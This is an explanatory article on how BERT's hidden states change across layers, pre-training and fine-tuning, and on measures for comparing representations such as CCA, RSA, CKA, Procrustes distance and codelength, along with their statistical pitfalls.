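# How BERT's Hidden States Change Across Layers, Pre-training and Fine-tuning

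## What is a hidden state in BERT, and in what ways does it change?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google published in October 2018. It takes in text and returns a vector, a list of numbers, for every word. Models of this type are called encoders and, unlike chatbots, do not write replies. People use BERT's vectors to classify documents, pick out names, rank search results or find the passage that answers a question.

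BERT computes a vector for each word through a series of layers. Each layer replaces every word's vector with a new one that depends on the surrounding words. A hidden state is the vector for one word at one layer. A word's hidden state changes from layer to layer, even when the model's weights, the stored numbers each layer uses in its computation, stay the same. Training also changes hidden states because it changes the weights. In papers on BERT, the "evolution" of its representations may refer to either kind of change.

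### One token's path through twelve layers

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) illustrate BERT with the sentence "my dog is hairy". BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while a rarer one such as "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". BERT then adds a classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator token at the end, so the example has six tokens. Here we follow the token "hairy" through BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, which has 12 layers, 768 numbers per hidden state and 110 million weights.

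The model makes the starting vector for "hairy" by adding three vectors that it looks up in learned tables. One represents the token, one its position in the sequence, and one whether it is in the first or second text segment. The surrounding words don't affect this vector yet, so "hairy" has the same 768 numbers in any text where it is the fifth token of the first segment.

Context enters through attention, the central step of the Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for machine translation. From each token's hidden state, the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query of token i and the key of token j together determine how much of j's value goes into i's update:

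weight(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √64) / Σₘ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √64)

update(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) v(j)

The weights for one token add up to 1, and 64 is the length of the query and key vectors. BERT-base does this computation twelve times in parallel in every layer, each time with different learned matrices, then joins the twelve results into 768 numbers and multiplies them by one more matrix. BERT can also use later tokens, whose weights would be zero in a left-to-right model, so the update for "dog" can draw on "hairy" as well as "my".

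A feed-forward step follows attention and treats each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. Each layer has its own feed-forward weights, which it applies to every token. Since this step never mixes tokens, information from other tokens can reach the hidden state of "hairy" only through attention.

Neither step overwrites the vector. The model adds the output of each step to the vector that went in (the residual connection) and then rescales the sum (layer normalization). With h for the old hidden state of one token and h′ for the new one, a whole layer is

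u = Norm(h + Attention(h, all tokens))

h′ = Norm(u + FeedForward(u))

Each layer thus changes the hidden state and passes the result on. The original word can remain identifiable from the hidden state at every layer, or the changes can gradually make it harder to identify. The architecture allows both, and which one happens depends on the training.

To predict a token, BERT applies a small extra transformation to the final hidden state, scores the resulting vector against every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. For the scoring, it reuses the table of token vectors from the input, as Vaswani and colleagues' model also did. Wherever BERT has to predict a token, training therefore pushes the final hidden state towards something that matches that token's entry in the table.

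### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT is trained in two stages. Pre-training, the first and far longer stage, needs only unlabelled text. BERT used 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, which the model went through about 40 times in a million steps of 256 sequences each. A left-to-right model can learn from such text by predicting each next token. BERT attends in both directions, so predicting the next token would be trivial because that token is already in the input. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid some of the tokens and trained the model to recover them from the context on both sides, which is called masked language modeling (MLM).

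The procedure randomly selects 15% of the tokens for prediction. Suppose it selects "hairy" in "my dog is hairy". It replaces the word with a mask symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time, as in "my dog is apple", and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10% of the time. Overall, 12% of all tokens are masked, 1.5% are replaced with a random word, and 1.5% are selected but left unchanged. In all three cases, the correct answer is the original word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that BERT assigns to it.

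BERT's training uses this split because the mask symbol never occurs once the model is in use. If BERT had to predict only at mask symbols, training would do little to shape the hidden states of ordinary words. With the split, any visible word may be one that the model has to predict, and it may also be wrong. The hidden state of a visible word must therefore support a prediction of the word in its own position as well as supply context for the others. When Devlin and colleagues used the mask symbol in every case, accuracy after further training on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 84.3%, compared with 84.2% with the split. But for a name-finding program that used BERT's hidden states without further training of BERT, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.9 to 94.0 out of 100. The split seems to matter mostly for the hidden states themselves,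 and further training can make up for much of the difference.

BERT's other pre-training task is next-sentence prediction. The input is two segments of text. Half of the time the second segment follows the first in the original text, and half of the time it comes from elsewhere in the corpus. BERT must predict which from the final hidden state of the CLS token. Devlin and colleagues reported that scores fell without this task, but Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, dropped it and matched or slightly improved on the results. They suspected that the original comparison had removed the task but kept the paired input. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, attributed the task's weakness to its being too easy, since a change of topic usually reveals the random segment. When BERT has only been pre-trained, the content of its CLS vector comes largely from next-sentence prediction,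 and Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence until the model is trained further.

Fine-tuning is further training for a particular task, using labelled examples. The researcher removes the prediction layer and adds a small new layer, called a task head, on top of the twelve layers. For classifying a whole text, the head takes only the final hidden state of CLS as input, and with K possible labels it is a matrix of K × 768 weights. For labelling every word, such as marking whether it is part of a name, the same kind of head takes each token's final hidden state in turn. For question answering, the head consists of two vectors, and the tokens whose final hidden states best match them mark the start and end of the answer.

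Fine-tuning normally adjusts all the model's weights along with the head, so every layer can change. But it is much shorter than pre-training, which took a million steps. On GLUE, a standard collection of English tasks, Devlin and colleagues went through each training set three times in batches of 32, which is roughly 230 steps for the smallest set they report and 37,000 for the largest.

### Three kinds of change

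Let h(i, l, t) be the hidden state of token i at layer l after t steps of training, where layer 0 is the sum of looked-up vectors and layer 12 is the top. For the six tokens of the example, BERT-base holds 6 × 13 = 78 hidden states at any given t. We can use this notation to specify what a given study of "evolution" has varied.

First, a hidden state can change from layer to layer within a trained model, as l varies. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) uses "evolution" in this sense, following a token from its context-free starting vector to the top layer. The paper compares masked training, left-to-right training and translation, using the same data and starting weights. Its masked model follows BERT's masking recipe but is smaller (six layers, 512 numbers per hidden state), so the findings apply to BERT only by analogy until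 someone tests them on BERT itself.

Other studies hold the layer fixed and vary t. They use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Running the same sentence through an early and a late checkpoint shows how pre-training changed the sentence's vectors. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) did this for five separately trained BERTs over two million steps of pre-training.

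Fine-tuning also moves t forward, but with a new objective and usually much less data. If pre-training ends at step T, s steps of fine-tuning change h(i, l, T) to h(i, l, T + s). Most studies compare only these two states. Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, tracked the change during fine-tuning on six tasks by saving ten checkpoints in each of three passes through the data.

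Changes across layers, during pre-training and during fine-tuning need not occur together. A layer in the finished model may change its input heavily, even if the way it does so barely changed during the last half of pre-training. Fine-tuning may shift the vectors of several layers by a similar amount, so that the difference between neighbouring layers stays about the same.

### Probes, seeds and the MultiBERTs

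It isn't clear what information a hidden state carries from looking at its 768 numbers, so researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, while keeping the model's own weights frozen. For example, they might give a probe the layer-7 vectors of many words and train it to name each word's part of speech. If it does well on new words, part of speech is readable from layer 7. Repeating the test at other layers or checkpoints shows where in the model and when in training it becomes readable. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the main weakness of this method is that the probe is trained separately from the model, so it may find a property that the model doesn't use in its own predictions.

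Another difficulty is that pre-training starts from random weights and takes its examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so repeating the same training procedure with a different seed produces a different model. The BERT that Google released came from a single run, so a finding about it might apply only to that run. To distinguish such findings from those that hold for the procedure in general, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT-base again with 25 seeds, for two million steps each, and released all the models. On most tasks, the original BERT's score fell within the range of the 25. However, it beat all of them at spotting duplicate questions and did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. These differences may come from chance, small differences in the training set-up, or both.

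For five of the runs, Sellam and colleagues also released 28 intermediate checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps up to 200,000 and every 100,000 after that. Much of the work on how BERT's hidden states develop uses these checkpoints. Their main gap is the period before step 20,000. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that much of the change had already happened by then, and trained 29 more checkpoints per seed to cover the earlier steps.

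Studies need to vary the fine-tuning seed and the pre-training seed separately to measure the effect of each. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues repeated every fine-tuning run five times, but started each repetition from the same pre-trained BERT. The spread of their results shows how much fine-tuning varies by chance, but not how another pre-trained BERT would behave. Hidden states from models with different pre-training seeds are also hard to compare directly, because the 300th number of a hidden state in one model has no particular relation to the 300th number in the other. Subtracting one vector from the other therefore reveals very little.

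### The successors, and why encoders remain in use

Many of the experiments also use two successors to BERT from 2019, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa is BERT with better training. Liu and colleagues used ten times as much text, larger batches, and a new choice of masked tokens each time a sequence was repeated, and they dropped next-sentence prediction. They concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained", so the released BERT reflects incomplete training. ALBERT uses one set of weights for all its layers, so every layer applies the same function to the hidden states. It also stores only 128 numbers per token in its input table, where BERT-base stores 768. Together these two changes cut the base model from 108 million weights to 12 million. ALBERT also replaces next-sentence prediction with the task of telling whether two consecutive segments are in the right order.

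At the end of 2024, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, part of a new generation of BERT-style models. Its base version has 22 layers, and it is trained with 30% of tokens masked and without next-sentence prediction. It accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512. Some of its changes directly affect hidden states. ModernBERT adds position during the attention step instead of in the starting sum, so a token's vector at layer 0 contains no information about its position. Only every third layer lets all tokens attend to one another; the other layers limit attention to a window of 128 tokens. Results from the original BERT about position, or about the reach of one token's influence, need retesting on a model like this.

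*EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) presents models of 210 million to 2.1 billion weights that cover 15 languages. Half of all tokens were masked for most of training, and 10% in the last phase. Both teams released checkpoints saved during pre-training.

Encoders get little public attention compared with chatbots, but researchers keep working on them, mostly for practical reasons. They need little enough computation to run over millions of documents, and the search step that finds relevant texts for a chatbot often uses one. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025 alone, more than six years after its release. Converting text-generating models into encoders doesn't seem to make models trained as encoders from the start redundant either. In the same paper, an encoder with 400 million weights did better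 on MNLI than a left-to-right model with a billion, even after the larger model had received 50 billion tokens of additional masked training.

New encoders keep appearing for particular languages and fields. In *MrBERT*, Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues (2026) trained a ModernBERT-type model on 35 languages and derived Spanish, Catalan, legal and biomedical versions from it. In *Beyond IceBERT*, Einarsson (2026) trained a series of Icelandic models, with 12 million to a billion weights, on open data. The largest, trained from scratch, beat the previous standard Icelandic encoder on all eleven tasks. Einarsson estimates that training the base-size model took about four and a half hours on one machine with four graphics processors. A university group can therefore train a model of this size several times, with different seeds or data, and compare the models' internals.

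Ettin, a set of models from Weller and colleagues, is probably the most useful recent release for such comparisons. The models range from 17 million to a billion weights, and the release includes 236 checkpoints per model and the training data in the order the models received it. Each size comes as a pair, an encoder and a left-to-right model, with the same layers and training data. The two differ in their training objective (and the associated masking) and in the direction of attention. Researchers can therefore use a pair to check whether a pattern in BERT's hidden states is specific to masked training or also appears in left-to-right models.

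## How can two sets of hidden states be compared?

Subtracting an old hidden state from a new one is a fair measure of change only if both vectors use the same coordinates. Hidden states from before and after a short fine-tuning run roughly share coordinates, because fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights. For models trained from different seeds, or checkpoints far apart in training, the difference reflects changes in both the information and the coordinates.

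Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain how coordinates can change without affecting the output. Suppose one model multiplies its hidden states X by a weight matrix W. A second model with hidden states XA and weights A⁻¹W, where A is an invertible matrix, computes the same product, since XA · A⁻¹W = XW. The matrix A can rotate the space, stretch it, or both. Models trained from different seeds are especially likely to differ by a rotation. If the random starting weights are distributed equally in all directions, plain gradient descent is as likely to reach one set of hidden states as a rotated copy of it. This holds only approximately for BERT, because its layer normalization and optimizer treat coordinates one at a time.

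In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained image classifiers from several seeds, some on correct labels and some on shuffled ones. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to each other than those trained on shuffled labels. A measure that allows for a change of coordinates revealed this, but Euclidean and cosine distances between the raw vectors didn't.

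Several measures can compare two sets of hidden states, and they differ in which changes they ignore. In the formulas below, X is a matrix with one row for each of n tokens and one column for each coordinate of the hidden state, and Y holds the hidden states of the same n tokens from another layer, checkpoint or model. All the measures except the cosine version of RSA start by subtracting each column's mean.

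Suppose four tokens have the two-number hidden states (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), which are the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 90 degrees moves each corner to the next one, a distance of √2, or about 1.41, but the square looks the same. Stretching the first axis tenfold instead gives (10,0), (0,1), (−10,0) and (0,−1), the corners of a long, thin diamond. The stretch also loses no information, since dividing the first coordinate by ten restores the square, but it changes which points are close together.

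### Canonical correlation: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s, searches for directions along which two sets of vectors agree. Choose a direction w in the first space and a direction s in the second, and project every token's hidden state onto them. The result is two lists of n numbers, Xw and Ys. CCA picks the w and s that make the correlation between the lists as high as possible:

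ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Ys)

It then picks a second pair of directions in the same way, with the condition that the new lists are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller space has no directions left. For two layers of BERT-base the outcome is 768 correlations between 0 and 1. A single matrix decomposition yields all of them, as the singular values of

Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2)

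where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the two sets and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. The outer factors divide out the spread in each direction, so stretching an axis has no effect. In the example, both the rotated and the stretched copy are invertible linear transformations of the square, and both correlations are exactly 1.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) brought CCA to neural networks. It first finds the directions in which each set varies most and keeps just enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. Then it runs CCA on those directions and averages the correlations. It drops the low-variance directions because many of them are mostly noise. In one layer of an image classifier, 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Dropping directions can also hide a change, as it does in the stretched example. There the first axis holds 200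 of the 202 units of variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA drops the second axis. The remaining axis still correlates perfectly with the original, so the score stays at 1.

Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, is Morcos and colleagues' alternative. They found that many of the correlations between a layer's current and final states were still changing after the network's performance had settled, which suggested that those directions didn't matter much. PWCCA therefore keeps all the directions but weights them:

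PWCCA distance = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢ ρᵢ,  with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the list Xwᵢ scaled to length 1, xⱼ is the j-th column of X, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A direction gets a larger weight if it accounts for more of the original numbers in X. For both copies in the example, both correlations are 1, so the distance is 0 whatever the weights are.

Between 0 and 1, the weights affect the result, and they come from X alone. Swapping the two sets can therefore change the result, which is why Morcos and colleagues call PWCCA a pseudo-distance. Rotating X can also change it, because the absolute values in the formula depend on the axes. Strictly, PWCCA is unaffected by any linear transformation of the second set only, although it is often described as unaffected by transformations of either set. Voita and colleagues still found it stable enough to use as the basis for their measure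 of token change.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should not ignore stretching. Networks trained from different seeds tend to share their high-variance directions, and distances between examples, which depend mainly on those directions, carry useful information. CCA, which ignores stretching, gives the same score to two networks that share only their highest-variance directions and to two that share only their lowest-variance ones. The measures in the next two sections respond to stretching, though one does so less reliably than the others.

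### RSA with a cosine kernel

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the relations between tokens within each set of hidden states, so the two sets don't need to share coordinates. It came from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain recordings with models that had no coordinates in common with them. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) used RSA to compare pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT. They drew 5,000 tokens at random and ran the same texts through both models. For each model, they computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of tokens, about 12.5 million pairs. The RSA score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of similarities.

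Cosines between hidden states don't change when the whole space rotates or when hidden states get longer or shorter, even by different amounts for different tokens. Adding the same vector to every hidden state does change the cosines, but it doesn't affect the measures that subtract the mean first.

In the original square, opposite corners have a cosine of −1 and neighbouring corners a cosine of 0. The same is true of the rotated square and the diamond, so RSA is 1 in both cases. It is 1 for the diamond only because the four points lie exactly on the axes. If the square is turned by 45 degrees before it is stretched, two of the four neighbouring pairs have a cosine of about 0.98 and the other two about −0.98, and RSA falls to about 0.51. So cosine RSA generally responds to stretching, by an amount that depends on where the points lie.

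### Linear CKA and Procrustes distance

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, also compares tables of relations between tokens. Its linear version uses dot products where RSA uses cosines, so the lengths of the vectors count. The comparison of the two n × n tables reduces to a formula with much smaller matrices:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

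where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set is a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other, and 0 if no coordinate in one set correlates with any coordinate in the other.

For the square and the diamond, all the matrices are diagonal. The diagonal entries are 2 and 2 for XᵀX, 200 and 2 for YᵀY, and 20 and 2 for YᵀX. The numerator is 20² + 2² = 404 and the denominator is √8 × √40,004, or about 565.7, so CKA is 404/565.7 = 0.714. Stretching the square further would hardly lower CKA, which approaches 1/√2, or about 0.707. When the original points spread over many dimensions, a stretch that leaves a single dominant direction can lower CKA much more.

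Procrustes distance takes the more literal approach of rotating one set onto the other and measuring the gap that remains. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, applies it to BERT and 14 other models before and after further training. The calculation has three steps: subtract the means, divide each matrix by its overall size ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖, and find the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings the two closest together. The distance that remains is

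d = √(2 − 2s),  s = (sum of the singular values of XᵀY) / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

The distance d ranges from 0 for sets that match after rotation to √2, about 1.41, for sets with nothing in common. For the diamond, the singular values of XᵀY are 20 and 2, ‖X‖ is 2 and ‖Y‖ is √202, so s = 22/28.43 = 0.774 and d = 0.672. If the two sets have different numbers of coordinates, one can add zeros to the set with fewer, as *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) does to compare text models.

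CKA and Procrustes distance ignore the same changes, but they weight directions differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) traces this to the singular values of XᵀY: CKA uses the sum of their squares, while Procrustes distance uses their sum. In the diamond, the second axis contributes 4 of the 404 units in CKA's numerator, about 1%, and 2 of the 22 in the Procrustes sum, about 9%. CKA therefore depends more heavily on the few directions with the most variance. The difference shrinks as the similarity approaches its maximum, and a CKA close to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes distance.

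The main evidence for CKA over CCA is a matching test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different random seeds, then checked whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA, which is about the level of guessing. They also ran the test on Transformer encoders, the architecture that BERT uses, and there all the measures did clearly better than guessing. The test is therefore weaker evidence against PWCCA for BERT than the image-network scores suggest, although people often cite it as a general defeat for CCA.

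### Subspace angles

All of these measures need the same tokens on both sides. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues wanted to compare the directions that hold part-of-speech information with those that hold, say, sentiment, and the labelled texts for the two tasks are different. They compared the probes instead of the hidden states. A linear probe with c possible labels is a matrix of 768 × c weights, and its columns span the set of directions that the probe reads. For two probes A and B, the steps are to find perpendicular unit vectors Q_A and Q_B that span the same directions as the probes' columns, multiply them to get M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B, and convert the singular values of M to angles:

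angle = arccos(singular values of M)

Angles of 0 degrees mean that the probes use the same directions, and angles of 90 degrees mean that the directions are unrelated. The angles don't depend on how strongly or in what combination each probe uses its directions, but they do depend on the coordinates of the hidden states. Suppose a probe reads a property from the first axis of the square. After a 90-degree rotation, the property lies along the second axis, so the probe's direction has also turned by 90 degrees. The tenfold stretch doesn't turn the probe's direction. Subspace angles are the only measure in this example that detects the rotation.

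Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found angles above 80 degrees between BERTs with different seeds at the same training step, and about 60 degrees between BERTs that shared their starting weights but saw slightly different data. They conclude that the starting weights affect what is learned more than small differences in data do. But the results are equally consistent with models from different seeds storing much the same information, each in its own arbitrary coordinates. Angles are easier to interpret within a single training run, because the coordinates carry over from one checkpoint to the next.

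| Measure | Square rotated by 90° | First axis stretched tenfold | Changes that never affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance moved | 1.41 | 4.5 | None |
| Mean CCA correlation | 1 | 1 | Any invertible linear transformation |
| SVCCA | 1 | 1 | The same, if the cut keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA distance | 0 | 0 | Any invertible linear transformation of the second set |
| Cosine RSA | 1 | 1 (0.51 if turned by 45° first) | Rotation; lengthening or shortening of individual vectors |
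| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 | Rotation, uniform scaling |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0.67 | Rotation, uniform scaling |
| Subspace angle (probe on the first axis) | 90° | 0° | Recombination of the probe's own directions |

### Codelength

Codelength measures how easily a probe can extract one property, such as part of speech, from a set of hidden states. Two layers or two checkpoints are then compared through their codelengths. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, define it through an imagined transmission. A sender has the hidden states and the correct labels, a receiver has only the hidden states, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, n labels with K possible values cost n log₂ K bits. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, that label costs only −log₂ p bits. But the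 receiver needs the probe too, so its weights add to the bill:

codelength = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between α, a distribution over weights that both sides agreed on beforehand, and β, the distribution that training arrives at. This term is small when the probe needs only a few weights and their values can be rough. The second term measures the fit as the number of bits needed for the labels yᵢ given the hidden states xᵢ, averaged over probe weights drawn from β.

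The online code, unlike the variational code, never transmits the probe's weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next portion. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the number of labels each time. The total code length is small when the probe learns the property from few examples.

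Either term of the codelength can fall while accuracy stays flat. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label gets the highest probability. Suppose a probe labels 10,000 tokens correctly, giving each correct label a probability of 0.6. Encoding the labels then takes about 7,370 bits. If the probability rises to 0.99, encoding them takes about 145 bits, but accuracy is still 100%. Encoding the probe can also take fewer bits, when the hidden states become better organised and a simpler probe predicts the labels equally well.

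Voita and Titov's experiments used ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT. Probes for part of speech reached 97.5% accuracy on its first contextual layer and 97.3% on its second, and a different probe seed could reverse the order. The codelengths were 85,000 bits for the first layer and 103,000 for the second, and the difference remained clear across five seeds. The variational and online codes gave similar totals on seven linguistic tasks, but they can order the layers differently when the codelengths are close. For named entities, layer 1 had the shorter variational code (27,000 bits against 30,000), while layer 2 had the slightly shorter online code (26,000 against 27,000). A difference of a few per cent in codelength is probably not worth interpreting.

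Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use the variational code to follow BERT through pre-training and divide each codelength by that of the untrained model at step 0. This puts tasks with very different numbers of labels on a common scale. A linear probe can undo any invertible linear transformation, so rotating or stretching the hidden states doesn't change the best possible fit. It may change the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights, since the agreed distribution α gives shorter codes to probes that use few of the coordinates.

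### How many tokens, which inputs and what baseline?

CCA and its variants need far more tokens than the hidden states have dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when the dimensions equal or outnumber the examples, every measure that disregards invertible linear transformations gives the same score whatever the data. With 500 tokens and 768 coordinates, one can write any list of 500 numbers as a combination of the coordinates, so CCA always finds a perfect match. Going slightly above 768 doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 tokens, the two sets of 768 coordinates have to fit into a space of 999 dimensions, where they must overlap in at least 537. At least 537 of the 768 correlations then equal 1 even if the two models have nothing in common. Voita and colleagues used more than 100,000 tokens for hidden states of 512 numbers, which brings the average squared correlation between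 unrelated sets down to about 0.005. (Tokens from the same sentence are not independent, so the effective sample is somewhat smaller.)

CKA and Procrustes distance still work with few tokens, but they overstate similarity. Each token's dot product with itself is large in both tables, and with few tokens and many dimensions these diagonal entries dominate the comparison. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the similarity of unrelated sets grows in proportion to d/n, the number of dimensions over the number of examples. For pure noise spread evenly over all directions, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d). At 768 dimensions, that is below 0.01 with 100,000 tokens and about 0.73 with 290. Real hidden states concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller but not zero. RSA as Merchant and colleagues compute it leaves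 out the diagonal, which avoids this source of error.

The most common remedy is a debiased CKA that leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for the missing entries. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that it effectively corrects the inflated scores of language models with many dimensions and few samples. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) extends the correction to cases where researchers observe only some of the neurons. This matters more for brain recordings than for BERT, whose 768 numbers are all available. Gröger and colleagues offer a method that works for any measure. They shuffle the tokens in one of the two sets so that the rows no longer correspond, compute the score many times, and count only similarity above what the shuffled data produce. The same shuffling can correct for a search over layers,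 which is needed because reporting the best match among the 144 pairs of layers of two BERT-base models raises the score even if no pair is truly similar.

The correction can change a conclusion. One influential claim is that large networks converge on the same representation as they grow, even when one processes images and another text. When Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration, this trend largely disappeared for CKA and similar global measures, but agreement about which examples are nearest neighbours remained.

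Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, meaning a formula whose average over finite samples equals the true value. They analyse a close relative of CKA that does have one. It measures the distance between the two tables of dot products without dividing by their sizes, so scaling all the hidden states by the same factor changes it. They argue only that this measure is easier to estimate from limited data, not that it is better in general. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models was stable from about 10,000 images. That figure may not hold for BERT, but one can run the same check by repeating the measurement on subsets of the tokens.

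Second, both models must process the same inputs, so that row i of X and row i of Y belong to the same token in the same sentence. This is easy for two checkpoints of one model, but BERT and RoBERTa have different vocabularies and may split a word differently. A common solution is to average the hidden states of a word's pieces and compare whole words.

A comparison also needs a baseline, since a distance of 0.3 means little on its own. The usual baseline is the distance between models that differ only in their random seed. When Voita and colleagues compared training objectives, the PWCCA distances between objectives were much larger than those between seeds, so the objectives plausibly caused the difference. In Morcos and colleagues' study of image classifiers, networks trained on shuffled labels were as far from one another as they were from networks trained on correct labels. Without the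 distances among the shuffled-label networks, the large distance between the two groups could be mistaken for an effect of the labels. RSA can pick up differences that don't affect a model's behaviour, so as a related precaution Merchant and colleagues repeated BERT's pre-training three times, fine-tuned each copy, and averaged the results.

### Moving CKA without changing the network

Even with enough data and a good baseline, a similarity score may not track what a network does. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, made this point about linear CKA with a theorem and a set of experiments. Take a set of hidden states X with its mean subtracted, leave a fraction ρ of the points in place (call them S), and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the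 altered set approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

where D estimates how many dimensions the data effectively use. In the square, moving only the corner (1,0) leaves ρ = 3/4. The other three corners have the mean (−1/3, 0), every point has length 1, and D = 2. The limit is 3 × 1/9 × √2, or about 0.47, although three of the four points haven't moved. When one point out of tens of thousands moves far enough, CKA falls close to 0.

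The moved points need not be outliers. Davari and colleagues took 10,000 hidden states from an image classifier and shifted some of them in a direction that kept the classes apart. CKA dropped to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, the table of similarities between all pairs of its layers. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% when all layers were made as similar as possible, and 85.4% when they were made as dissimilar as possible. It was also 85.5% when the map was made to show a Christmas tree. In one of the altered networks, part of a single class had moved away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

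A high CKA score can also be misleading. CKA was fairly high between the early layers of a trained image classifier and those of an untrained one, even though their features were plainly different. According to earlier work cited by Davari and colleagues, CKA can also stay high after low-variance directions that a probe needs are removed.

These experiments used image networks, and the most striking one required training a network specifically to produce the effect. Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. In BERT, layer normalization limits how far a hidden state can lie from the rest, so the extreme outlier in the theorem can't occur, though the hidden states of a whole group of tokens can still shift moderately. The results show that a CKA value alone isn't enough to infer whether a network's function has changed or stayed the same.

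They advise using several measures and relating each to the kind of similarity it captures. Billa cites their work as the reason for reporting Procrustes distance beside CKA. In all 190 of Billa's runs under standard training, the two measures agreed on whether change rose or fell with depth. This agreement makes it less likely that outliers or the weighting of directions explain the result, but it is weaker evidence against an effect of sample size. Billa averaged the hidden states over each text and used 290 texts, fewer than the 768 dimensions of BERT-base, and in that range both measures overstate similarity. This error is less likely to change the direction of a trend across layers than the measured size of the change at any one layer.

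## What happens to a word's identity between the first layer and the last?

Voita and colleagues found in 2019 that a word's identity becomes hard to detect in the middle layers of a masked language model and clear again near the top. This happens even though the model starts from the word's own vector and ends by predicting the word in the same position.

### One network, three objectives

Voita and colleagues trained the same small encoder for translation, LM and MLM, each time from the same starting weights. It had six layers, eight attention heads per layer, 512 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. All three versions were trained on the same English sentences, taken from 5.8 million English–German pairs, and only the translation version also used the German. The findings were the same when they repeated the experiments with other random seeds, with a smaller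 set of 2.5 million pairs, and with up to 38 million English–French pairs.

The three versions differ in what a hidden state has to help predict. In "my dog is hairy", LM uses the top hidden state of "dog" to predict "is", while MLM uses it to predict "dog" itself. In translation, a second network, the decoder, reads all of the encoder's top-layer states and produces the German sentence, so no single encoder state has to predict anything. The models aren't perfectly matched, because MLM trained for a million steps and the other two only until they stopped improving. LM also attends only to earlier tokens, so it differs from MLM in the direction of attention as well as the objective.

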